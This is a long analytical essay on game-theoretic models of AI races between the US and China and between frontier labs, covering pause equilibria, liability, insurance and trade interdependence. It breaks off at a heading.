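Racing against a rival who pauses has the same effect as adding 0.15 to a country's side of the gap. The model has four possible results, depending on the numbers. In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both race. In Trust, both pausing and both racing are stable. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races. In Safe Harmony, both pause.

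### One case worked through

Suppose the countries are level, the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1. Each has a 50% chance of winning if both make the same choice, while a country that races alone has an 82% chance. If a safe win is worth 100 points, each country's average payoffs for three values of C are as follows.

| | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 50 | 50 | 50 |
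| **Race while the rival pauses** | 57 | 33 | −53 |
| **Pause while the rival races** | 6 | −19 | −104 |
| **Both race** | 28 | −3 | −108 |
| **Result** | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |

When C is 1, racing is better whatever the rival does, so the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 3, a country does better to pause if its rival pauses (50 against 33) but to race if its rival races (−3 against −19). When C is 10, pausing is better even if the rival races, though only slightly.

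The appendix gives the exact points at which the choice changes. If the rival pauses, a country does better to pause when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − P) − 1,

where P is now that country's own chance of winning if both make the same choice. Here this comes to 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or 1.59. If the rival races, the condition is

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × (1 − P) − 1,

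which comes to 8.86. Level rivals are therefore in Preemption below 1.59, in Trust between the two values and in Safe Harmony above 8.86.

Within Trust, a country needs less confidence in its rival as C rises. When C is 2, it has to be 79% sure that the rival will pause, but this falls to 48% when C is 3 and 20% when C is 5. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim about imperfect inspections, but only for governments that already think catastrophe is much worse than defeat. A government that ranks catastrophe and defeat equally has a C of zero, which puts level rivals firmly in Preemption. Katzke and Futerman's own example uses this equal ranking, but they can still favour restraint because nobody in their example suffers defeat if both hold back.

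A smaller prize also helps. If W falls to 0.7, the two switching points drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty also lowers them, to about 0.8 and 2.2 when σ is 0.2. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always wins in their formulas, so σ represents doubt about who will win.

### What a lone pause achieves

If one of two evenly matched countries pauses alone, the other usually wins the race, so the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15% to about 12%. In Preemption, the country that pauses gives up most of its prospects for that small gain, and its rival has no reason to follow. In Trust, pausing is still a mistake if the rival is going to race, but the only thing either country lacks is good reason to believe that the other will pause too.

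A clear lead changes this a lot. Suppose Δ is 0.2, so the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice, and C is 2. If the leader pauses while the follower races, the leader still has a 62% chance of winning. It does better to pause alone, because its payoff is 51 if it pauses and 45 if it races. The chance of catastrophe falls from 15% to below 6%.

Once the leader pauses, the follower gets a payoff of 21 by racing and 12 by pausing, so it races, and its chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. This is Subversion, where unilateral restraint is rational for the leader and the follower exploits it. The leader would get 88 if the follower paused as well, so it has a strong reason to offer the follower something in return for pausing.

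With this gap, Preemption turns into Subversion when C reaches 1.35. At 3.56 the follower also prefers to pause, as long as the leader does, and the result is Safe Harmony. Evenly matched rivals reach Safe Harmony only at 8.86, so the leader's advantage makes a pause easier to sustain, much as it did in the altered version of the RAND model in which only a racing winner causes harm. Roussel and colleagues don't say how many months of lead a gap of 0.2 represents, so it is hard to tell whether America's lead is big enough.

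### When the race has already started

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of catastrophe does nothing to stop a race that is already under way. His model looks at the moment when a country must decide whether to deploy AGI or let its rival do so. V is the value of a working system, π is the chance that it is safe, D is the cost of a catastrophe to each country and I is what the leader has to invest. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

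Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D.

The term with D is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. Let V be 100, π one half, D 300 and I 10. The leader's expected payoff is −110 and the follower's is −150, so each country would rather deploy first, even though it expects a heavy loss. If D rises to 3,000, the payoffs are −1,460 and −1,500, and deploying first is still better by 40. Tan calls the range of cases in which countries deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it grows as D rises.

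The result depends on what each model assumes will happen when one country waits. In Tan's model, the rival then deploys a system that is just as likely to fail, so waiting prevents no harm. Tan doesn't compare deploying with both countries waiting. Roussel and colleagues give a careful country some chance of winning against a racer, so the careful country's restraint removes a little of the risk, and a high enough C can lead that country to pause alone.

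Tan's result is therefore compatible with a trust dilemma, where racing is also the best response to a rival that races. But it rules out the idea that frightening both governments would be enough to end a race in which each assumes the other will deploy. Tan says that the RAND model describes the choice before the race begins.

Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race. Suppose a country thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%. Deploying first is now better by 80 points when D is 300, and by 350 when D is 3,000. The worse the catastrophe looks, the more urgent it seems to deploy before the less careful rival, and each side can believe the other is the less careful one. Tan finds the same reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

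### What each government believes

Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders increasingly see loss of control as a serious cost. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, and polls in which about 60% of Americans supported such a pause. President Biden then signed an order on AI safety, 28 countries meeting at Bletchley Park in Britain signed a declaration that raised concerns about catastrophic risks, and several countries set up AI safety institutes.

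This evidence shows that the worry spread from researchers to officials, but not whether the people now in power would consider a catastrophe worse than defeat by a rival. Trump has revoked Biden's order and calls the warnings a hoax, and the polls don't measure opinion in Beijing.

Roussel and colleagues give both countries the same C and leave differing beliefs to later work, but their formulas can be applied to each country separately. If the rivals are evenly matched, one sceptical government can draw the other into a race, as in the RAND model. For example, if C is 1 for Washington and 3 for Beijing, both race.

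With a gap of 0.2, the outcome depends on which state is the sceptic. If C is 1 for the leader and 5 for the follower, each would pause if the other did. Even a leader that isn't very worried about catastrophe has little reason to take a 15% risk of spoiling a victory it will probably get anyway. If C is 5 for the leader and 1 for the follower, the leader pauses and the follower races. A sceptical leader is therefore less of an obstacle than a sceptical follower, provided that it accepts the 15% estimate. A leader that thinks racing is perfectly safe has no reason to pause.

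The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to the superintelligence statement, arguing that China would not stop. Roussel and colleagues report that the institute pointed to a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment announced by Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The institute concluded that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". In *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026), ITIF, another Washington think tank, makes much the same objection to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence in the United States.

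Roussel and colleagues reply that this assumes racing is better whatever the rival does. In their model, that is no longer true once C is high enough, and each country then gains from a pause that both observe. This is a good defence of a mutual moratorium, but the institute was objecting to a unilateral one. The model supports that objection for level rivals unless C is above 8.86, and for a leader with a comfortable advantage only while C is low.

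Wu's speech is also weak evidence of what the Chinese government wants. ChinaTalk (2025) described it as the first time that a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence, after years of more cautious talk. A few months later, Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued for putting safety first in an interview with China Daily (*Superintelligence development*, 2026). Rendall and colleagues judge that China isn't obviously racing to superintelligence, and warn that American talk of a race could push it into one.

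James Pethokoukis, who wrote the institute's objection, himself favours talking to China. In *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence* (2025), he rejects a "preemptive pause" but wants each AI power to learn soon what the others believe about AGI and how they would act. He recalls that Nikita Khrushchev couldn't sleep for several days after his first full briefing on nuclear weapons, in 1953. Truman and Eisenhower were also appalled by the prospect of nuclear war. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union kept competing, because each distrusted the other's intentions and doubted that its own weapons would survive an attack.

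### A trust dilemma without superintelligence

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, also see a trust dilemma between the United States and China, but they write about AI in general. In their view, a race is a contest for something that only one side can have, and AI models aren't like that. Anyone can download and run the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and one country's use doesn't stop another's. They also reject the comparison with Chicken. The "stag" that the two countries can catch only together is partly the gain from commercial AI and partly the prevention of shared mistakes, such as an escalation that starts because one side overestimates the threat from the other.

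Which game two countries are in depends on how they rank the outcomes, not on whether they can use the same model. They could run identical software and still compete for military superiority, which only one of them can have. Babic and Wong's argument is more convincing for commercial products, where one country can gain without making the other less safe, than for cyberattack tools.

People therefore disagree about which game describes AI partly because they have different kinds of AI, and different decisions, in mind. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of tests of how language models choose in such dilemmas, treats races for capability as a prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as Chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. If that is right, two countries could cooperate on safety while they compete on capability. Rendall and colleagues similarly think that joint safety research might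 succeed even if attempts to limit AI fail, and that it would make the first country to deploy superintelligence more likely to know how to control it.

But making racing safer also makes it more tempting. If joint research cut the risk in Roussel and colleagues' model from 15% to 5% without slowing the racers, evenly matched rivals would stay in a prisoner's dilemma until C reached about 6.8, rather than 1.6.

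## The case that competing firms will restrain themselves for profit

The RAND model treats AGI as a prize that a country wins or loses once. But companies earn money month by month from customers who can leave. Courts can also make them pay for damage, and a bad enough disaster would put all of them out of business. People who trust markets to stabilise AI competition therefore conclude that companies will slow down when their technology becomes dangerous, even if they care only about profit.

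Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explained how the pursuit of profit can restrain companies in other industries. If buyers know how safe a product is, they pay less for a dangerous one or don't buy it at all. An accident damages the maker's reputation, and lawsuits or new regulation may follow. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and officials for years therefore has reason to spend money on safety. Drug companies also want to be first to market, yet they rarely race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues thought the most likely reason was that regulators, courts and customers penalise them for their failures.

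They expected all these pressures to be weaker in AI. Customers can't check aviation software for themselves, and complex AI models are at least as hard to judge. Developers also find them hard to judge, so a company that wrongly thinks its system is safe will spend too little on safety even if its customers would pay for more.

Some of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars over a brake fault that could have killed pedestrians as well as drivers. Economists call such harm an externality, and companies tend to spend too little on preventing it because they don't bear it themselves. A company that causes a disaster also can't pay more in compensation than it has. Customers and courts mostly respond after something has gone wrong. If AI advanced in a sudden leap, they might respond too late, and the company that made the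 leap might no longer need anyone's goodwill.

Competition weakens these incentives further. If one company cuts its testing to move faster, its rivals fall behind and have a reason to cut theirs. This assumes that being first is a significant advantage. Askell and colleagues admitted that it may not be, since latecomers in many industries do better by copying the pioneer and learning from its mistakes.

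"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" lists five conditions that make it easier for companies to cooperate on safety while competing on everything else. One is trust, meaning how likely a company thinks the others are to be careful, which is p in the trust dilemma. The other four concern the payoffs: a large shared gain if everyone is careful, a small loss for a company that is careful alone, a small gain for one that is careless while the others are careful, and a large shared loss if nobody is careful.

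### Two firms and a safety threshold

The most developed argument that profit can restrain AI companies relies on the shared loss. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, wrote in the same month that Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. They asked when two firms that only want to maximise profit would do so without any government telling them to. Their model works as follows:

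- Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the sum of its past progress.
- A safety threshold marks the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. It rises at a constant speed g, which is between 0 and 1. A firm that moves along the threshold at speed g is pacing.
- There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time, and the risk stays the same or grows as the distance increases. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good, whichever of them caused it.
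- A firm's profits rise at rate α with its own capability and fall at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.
- Firms discount future profits at rate r.

The risk may rise as a race goes on, so Fudenberg and Koh convert it into a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant risk that would make a race starting at the threshold worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual, changing risk. The outcome depends on how the effective hazard compares with two cutoffs.

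| Effective hazard | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | They race, and steady pacing cannot last |
| Between the two cutoffs | Pacing and racing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not |

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3, g is 0.5 and the effective hazard is 0.9. The cutoffs are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. The hazard falls between them, so the firms are in the middle row.

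Suppose the two firms are level and exactly on the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at a rate of 0.5 with no danger, and each firm's future is worth 1 / (3 − 0.5), or 0.400, per unit of its initial profit. If both race, profits grow at a rate of 1, but the hazard of 0.9 works like extra discounting, so the future is worth 1 / (3 − 1 + 0.9), or 0.345. Both firms therefore prefer to pace.

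The cutoffs come from comparing the profit growth a firm gives up with the hazard it avoids. When both firms slow from racing to pacing, each loses 0.5 of profit growth and avoids a hazard of 0.9, so both are better off. A firm that slows while its rival keeps racing loses 1.0, because it gives up its own progress and still suffers from its rival's. It avoids a hazard of at most 0.9, so slowing alone leaves it worse off.

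### Why pacing and racing can both last

Pacing lasts because neither firm can gain by breaking away. If one speeds up, the other sees it and speeds up too. The first firm then gets no useful lead, and the value of its future falls from 0.400 to 0.345.

Firms keep racing because slowing down alone achieves little. If the firms are level, one firm slowing down doesn't reduce the danger, since the danger depends on whichever firm is ahead. A firm with a lead can reduce it, but only until its rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh take a leader that is on the threshold, with a capability of 0.20, and a rival at 0.10. If the leader slows down, the rival catches up in 0.2 units of time. There is no danger during that time, but the rival then keeps racing, and the leader has to race too, without its lead. Slowing down first is worth 0.340 to the leader, slightly less than the 0.345 it gets by racing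 from the start.

The same slowdown would be worthwhile if the rival raced to catch up and then paced, with a value to the leader of about 0.370 by the same arithmetic. The leader's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do once they are level, which makes this a trust dilemma between firms.

Below the lower cutoff, however, both firms prefer the race because they gain more from the growth in profits than they lose from the danger, so they face no dilemma. Above the upper cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

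Progress in safety research helps in this model. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, because a firm gives up much less growth by pacing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, safety research that cut the risk of a race also made racing more tempting. The results differ because safety research in Fudenberg and Koh's model raises the speed at which a firm can go without any danger, so careful firms benefit most.

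The result also depends on where the firms start. If they are already far above the threshold, they may prefer to keep racing, because waiting for safety research to catch up would mean giving up too much growth while their existing models remained dangerous. The result therefore supports Amodei's call for a slowdown only if firms are not too far above the threshold.

### What a hidden lead does

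Pacing works in this model because each firm notices at once when the other speeds up. In reality, companies use new AI models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between when a firm builds an AI model and when its rival sees it. A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on.

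Pacing fails at any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and is possible at any lag if the hazard is above the upper one. If the hazard is between the cutoffs and never rises above the upper one, pacing is possible only up to a certain maximum lag. With the example's numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, that maximum is about 0.6 units of time.

To put these arbitrary units in annual terms, suppose that firms discount the future at 15% a year, that a year of racing raises a firm's own profits by about half (α = 0.4), and that a year of its rival's racing cuts them by about a quarter (β = 0.3). If g is still one half, the cutoffs are 0.05 and 0.20 a year, or roughly a 5% and an 18% annual chance of disaster. Pacing can be sustained with a lag of up to eight months at a hazard of 0.06, and with a lag of more than three years at 0.10. Secrecy therefore matters most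 when the danger is barely large enough for the firms to want to pace.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting outsiders follow their internal progress. If an evaluator such as the nonprofit METR worked inside a company, it could tell a rival about a new model long before its release. This would shorten the lag before rivals learn of a firm's progress and make secret racing less rewarding.

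The lag may do more damage than their calculation shows, because they assume an unreleased model brings neither profit nor danger. But a company can use such a model to build the next one faster, which would make the hidden lead larger than L × (1 − g). People could also lose control of a model before its release.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, gives a less hopeful account of poor monitoring. It assumes that a firm that stops cannot start again. When the danger is high, each firm would like to stop if its rival does. When the firms cannot see each other clearly, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each holds out for the other to stop first.

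### Losses the firms leave out

The firms modelled in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* care about a disaster only because they would lose their future profits. A disaster that kills millions of people therefore matters to them exactly as much as one that only closes the industry. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took account of the harm to society.

With the annual figures above, two firms facing a hazard of 0.04 a year would both prefer to race. Over ten years, that hazard adds up to a 33% chance of disaster. For the firms this is a reasonable gamble, because their profits grow faster in the meantime. The people who would be harmed don't share those profits and have no say in the decision. Even perfect trust and monitoring between the firms would not protect these people, because neither firm wants to slow down.

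The cutoffs are also higher when AI offers faster growth. If a year of racing doubled a firm's profits instead of raising them by half, α would be about 0.7, and permanent racing would remain an equilibrium until the yearly chance of disaster reached roughly 30%. Profit therefore restrains firms less in a boom than in a mature industry, and companies currently expect AI to grow very fast.

### More rivals and a blurred threshold

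Several companies now build the most capable models, and the number of companies matters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models any number of labs competing for a commercial prize. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. The race starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all of them, but each lab considers only its own loss, so with three equal labs, each ignores two thirds of the industry's loss. Finishing earlier also improves a lab's chance of winning the prize.

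In Gan's illustration, the risk of catastrophe is 53% with two competing labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. Three competing labs finish in 18 months. If they could agree on a common pace that maximised their combined profits, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%.

Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that three labs would race at that speed, so the levels are not forecasts. The comparison between two labs and three is more informative, but it assumes that each lab contributes a smaller part of the danger when there are more of them. If each lab is equally dangerous however many there are, some labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises with every lab added, from one up to five.

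Gan is more pessimistic than Fudenberg and Koh partly because the labs in Gan's model choose a speed once and can't adjust it after watching their rivals, so no lab fears that speeding up will start a race. Real companies can respond, but not instantly and not always with good information. With more companies, each has to watch more rivals, and a single one that ignores the bargain can restart the race.

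*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes another pressure from outside any such bargain. Within a few months of a leading model's release, another company usually releases a better one, and someone offers a free open-weight model that performs about as well as the original. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms that pause together keep their profits, but two real companies that did so would gradually lose customers to those alternatives. They might also struggle to raise money, since investor documents projected that Anthropic would not make a profit until 2028 and OpenAI not until 2030.

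The safety threshold raises a different problem. Fudenberg and Koh's firms both know exactly where it is, but real companies have to judge what safety research can handle, and they may disagree. Suppose one company thinks its next model is safe to build and its rival thinks it isn't. The first company builds the model, believing it is still pacing, but its rival sees the start of a race and begins to race too. The bargain then collapses even though both companies kept it as they understood it.

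### What customers will pay for

Customers could still restrain companies by refusing to buy AI they don't trust, a possibility that none of these models includes. In their CNAS report, Geoffrey Gertz and Emily Kilcrease looked at whether the people who pay for AI want what American national security requires. They identified four markets, and the answer differs a good deal between them.

Business customers give the most reason to expect restraint. A bank or a power company has regulators to satisfy and a reputation to protect, so it will want to understand a system before letting it make decisions. Most people in the industry expect businesses to become the largest source of revenue, and Anthropic already earned most of its money from them. Gertz and Kilcrease think demand from businesses could start a "race to the top", in which developers compete to show that their models are reliable.

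But businesses have trouble telling which models those are. Developers publish a "model card" with each new release, describing the tests they ran and the risks they found. Model cards follow no common standard, and their main readers are other AI developers. Independent testers also write mainly for researchers. A cautious company may therefore buy a riskier model than it wanted, or none at all. Askell and colleagues described the same lack of information in 2019.

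Consumers are likely to demand less. Someone may worry that a chatbot will leak their personal data, but much less that it will help criminals attack a hospital they have never heard of. Experience with other online services suggests that few will read the terms or pay extra for safety.

Governments have more reason than other customers to care about catastrophes, and they can write safety requirements into their contracts. They can also use their buying power to push companies to weaken their safeguards. Gertz and Kilcrease point to a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over whether the company should loosen its limits on military and police use.

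A company can keep its best model for itself instead of selling access to it, and use it to write code, design drugs, trade shares or build the next model. No customer tests or rejects such a model, so the company may see little need for safeguards. Fewer people can misuse a model that stays inside one company, but customers have no influence over the models that rivals worry about most.

Even when customers want safety, they want safe products, not slower progress. A business that pays for a reliable model will usually also pay for a more capable one. One of Gan's calculations suggests that safety work might even speed up a race. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk at the labs' original speed would fall from 75% to 63%. But the labs would respond by putting more of their computing power into capability, so the risk would fall only to 66%, and a quarter of the benefit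 would be lost to the faster race.

### Courts

When David Sacks told AI companies that they could slow down by themselves, he relied on the threat of product-liability claims. If that threat is real, the law makes companies pay for some of the harm to others that the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model ignore.

AI companies face more lawsuits than before. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) cites a study by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, with a total of more than 700 since 2020. These cases range from copyright to deaths, so their number alone is weak evidence of how much courts will deter dangerous behaviour.

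A March 2026 verdict against two social media companies may matter more. A Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had damaged a young woman's mental health, in a case about features the companies had designed, such as infinite scroll, rather than what other users had posted. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications*, reports that lawyers are making much the same argument against OpenAI, Google and Character.AI, a maker of chatbot companions, over suicides and other harm to users. Meta and YouTube said they would appeal, and Character.AI had settled one of its cases. In October the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits accusing OpenAI of negligence.

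AI companies may also lack a defence that helped social media companies grow. Section 230, part of a 1996 American law, largely protects websites from liability for what their users post. CNAS cites legal scholars who have recently argued that it probably doesn't protect generative AI, because the model produces the content itself. However, courts have not settled how liability applies when someone misuses a model or a model acts on its own. CNAS would like Congress to settle this in advance, but expects judges to do it case by case.

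That uncertainty weakens the effect on companies now. A developer deciding how much to test this month's model can't know how a court will judge that decision in several years, after the developer has replaced the model many times. The chatbot cases also involve identifiable victims who used a company's product. It would be much harder to prove which developer was responsible for, say, an attack that combined several models, one of them open-weight.

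### Insurers

Insurance could make companies feel the threat of lawsuits much sooner. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that, at best, insurers charge less to companies that take precautions, those precautions become standard practice, and more businesses then feel able to use the technology. An insurer also has to investigate a risk before it sets a price. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, insurers often run simulated tests of how likely a model is to make errors, which amounts to an audit by a company with money at stake.

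In 2026, however, many insurers have moved towards excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* explains that one removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims, another removes only the advertising and related personal claims, and the third applies to products and completed work. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, said in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that insurers were "moving very quickly to limit this exposure".

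Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found 2,369 such exclusions in insurers' filings across 49 states by the middle of the year. A filing only gives an insurer the option of adding an exclusion to its policies, and few policies contain one so far. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that if they impose the exclusions, it will advise clients to go elsewhere.

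For now, most insurance cover for AI is unintentional. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers carry falls under ordinary policies that don't mention AI. An insurer can't charge more for a risk it hasn't noticed, so these policies do nothing to prevent accidents, though they may pay the victims.

Specialist policies do put a price on AI risk, but many have gaps. Some cover a model only for a purpose the customer declared in advance. Others exclude any "black-box" system whose workings the customer can't explain, which could rule out most advanced models. The policies are also small compared with the possible losses. Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, while insurers who specialise in AI think the largest developers may be building up liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI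 insurer Testudo, told The Wall Street Journal that the developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but that nobody sells it.

The lack of insurance could make some people more careful. Gallagher Re found that businesses that use other companies' AI bear most of the risk. Without cover, they have more reason to ask their suppliers hard questions, although they may use less AI instead. Sacks has suggested that an insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover a company's directors against personal claims if the company's own safety reports revealed a problem. This would put pressure on the people who decide how fast to develop AI, but it might also discourage them from writing such reports.

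Courts and insurers can do little about the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $500 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion of damage to others. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so liability exposes it to an expected loss of at most $5 billion, a tenth of the damage. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm already loses its entire future in a disaster, so a court could take nothing more from it. The $50 million policy from Munich Re would increase what this company could pay by 0.01%.

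## The case that trade and mutual dependence keep rivals stable

The fear of losing a trading partner might restrain governments, even though lawsuits and insurance premiums don't. A country that goes to war with a major customer or supplier loses sales, parts and investments, and the more the two trade, the more it loses. Scholars call this idea the commercial peace, and it concerns the risk of war rather than the pace of AI development.

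The economic cost of war doesn't guarantee peace by itself, because a government that knows war would ruin its trading partner may demand more, expecting the partner to give way. Erik Gartzke, Quan Li and Charles Boehmer therefore proposed another mechanism in *Investing in the Peace* (2001). Wars often start because neither side knows how determined the other is, and economic ties let governments show their determination without using force. Suppose a government would accept a loss of 10 to win a dispute it cares about, but only 2 if it is bluffing. If it imposes sanctions that cost its own economy 5, its rival can tell that it isn't bluffing. A government with no trade to cut off would have to move troops or ships to show the same determination.

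Gartzke and his co-authors tested whether financial ties reduce conflict, using yearly data on pairs of countries over much of the Cold War. Pairs with closer financial ties had fewer disputes in which either country threatened, displayed or used force against the other, even after allowing for trade, democracy and similar interests. However, similar interests are hard to measure, and the countries with open financial markets in those years were mostly on the same side.

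Trade may also affect how governments see each other long before a crisis. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* describes a study of strategic rivalry, in which two governments regard each other as threatening enemies. Pairs that traded more were significantly less likely to become rivals. But countries also trade less with those they already distrust. *Bilateral Trade and Political Conflict/Cooperation* examined 20 pairs of countries to see which tends to come first. In food and machinery, changes in trade helped to predict later changes in political relations somewhat more often than the reverse. In minerals, fuels and scientific equipment, political changes tended to come first. Between the United States and the Soviet Union, conflict helped to predict trade in more kinds of goods than trade helped to predict conflict. Sensitive technology seems more like the goods for which politics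 came first, which weakens the case that selling it will improve relations.

### Expected trade

Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (1996) made an important amendment. A government deciding between peace and war cares about the trade it expects in future, and today's volume is only a rough guide to that. If q is the chance that trade continues, T is what the country gains from it and S is what it would suffer if its partner cut it off, then depending on the partner is worth

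qT − (1 − q)S.

Suppose a country gains 10 from continued trade and loses 30 if its partner cuts it off. Depending on that partner has an expected value of 6 if the chance of continued trade is 90%, but −14 if the chance is 40%. If the government thinks that seizing what it needs by force would be worth −10, it prefers trade only when the chance of continued trade is above 50%. If the country depends more heavily on its partner, so that it would lose 60 from a cutoff, the chance has to be above about 71%. Dependence therefore makes peace more likely when a country trusts its supplier to keep trading, and less likely when it doesn't.

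Japan bought most of its oil from the United States before the Second World War. When the US government froze Japanese assets in July 1941 and oil shipments stopped, Japan's leaders expected their country to grow weaker every month, and they attacked the United States in December.

### Dependence as a weapon

A supplier can also exploit dependence. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman pointed out that banking and internet traffic pass through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what its rivals do there, or shut them out. In 2012, for example, SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, disconnected Iranian banks under European and American pressure. By July 2026, the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* was describing America's use of such power as blatant.

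Qiyuan Xu of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences still thinks that dependence keeps the peace, as long as it is mutual. In *Managing Sino-American interdependence*, Xu (2026) writes that America and China face "mutually assured economic pain" because their companies share production systems and financial markets. Xu thinks Europe's energy trade with Russia failed to prevent the invasion of Ukraine because it was lopsided and concentrated in one sector.

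*International Power* (2025) measures how lopsided trade is between two countries by comparing how much each depends on imports from the other, giving more weight to goods that are hard to replace. By that reasoning, a country can hold a lot of power through a product that makes up a tiny share of trade. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in semiconductors, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). America designs the best AI chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of them.

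Both governments have used these positions against each other since 2024. Most of the dates come from VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), and the source for the American suspension is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025).

| Date | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Widens its controls on chip technology | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to America |
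| April 2025 | Announces global tariffs | Restricts exports of seven rare earth elements |
| November 2025 | Suspends for a year a rule extending its controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies | Suspends the minerals ban for a year |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres | Extends the suspension by two months |

The truce of late 2025 is the best recent evidence for Xu's argument, because each side stepped back after finding out that the other could hurt it. It is much weaker evidence that trade builds trust, since each side kept its means of hurting the other and set a date when it could use them again.

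### Microchips and sneakers

The argument changes when the goods traded also make the buyer stronger. In *Microchips and sneakers*, Zeng (2024) asks why the United States and China became more hostile even though American trade with China grew more than 100-fold between 1980 and 2010, which should have made war much less attractive.

His explanation is that the disruption from a war ends eventually, while land or political gains may last. Suppose a weaker state wants something worth 100 to it and has a 30% chance of taking it by force. Its expected gain from fighting is 30, but war would cost it 40 in lost trade, so it stays at peace. After years of trade, including purchases of useful technology, its chance of success rises to 50% and the lost trade to 45. Its expected gain is now 50, so it would benefit from fighting. Its rival can foresee this, and has no reason to rely on the weaker state's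 promises to leave things as they are.

Zeng calls a state's ability to turn the gains from trade into military power its trade externality. He measured it for pairs of states using network analysis, which accounts for each state's position in the wider trade network. Consistent with the theory, he found that when neither state is overwhelmingly stronger, more trade in strategic goods promotes peace if the weaker state is poor at turning the gains into military power, but this effect fades as the weaker state gets better at it.

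AI chips are an extreme case. Buying sneakers makes a country richer, and it might spend some of that money on its army, but a country that buys AI chips can use them directly to train models that find security holes or plan military operations. The sale also narrows the lead that the leader in an AI race is trying to protect.

### The case for selling

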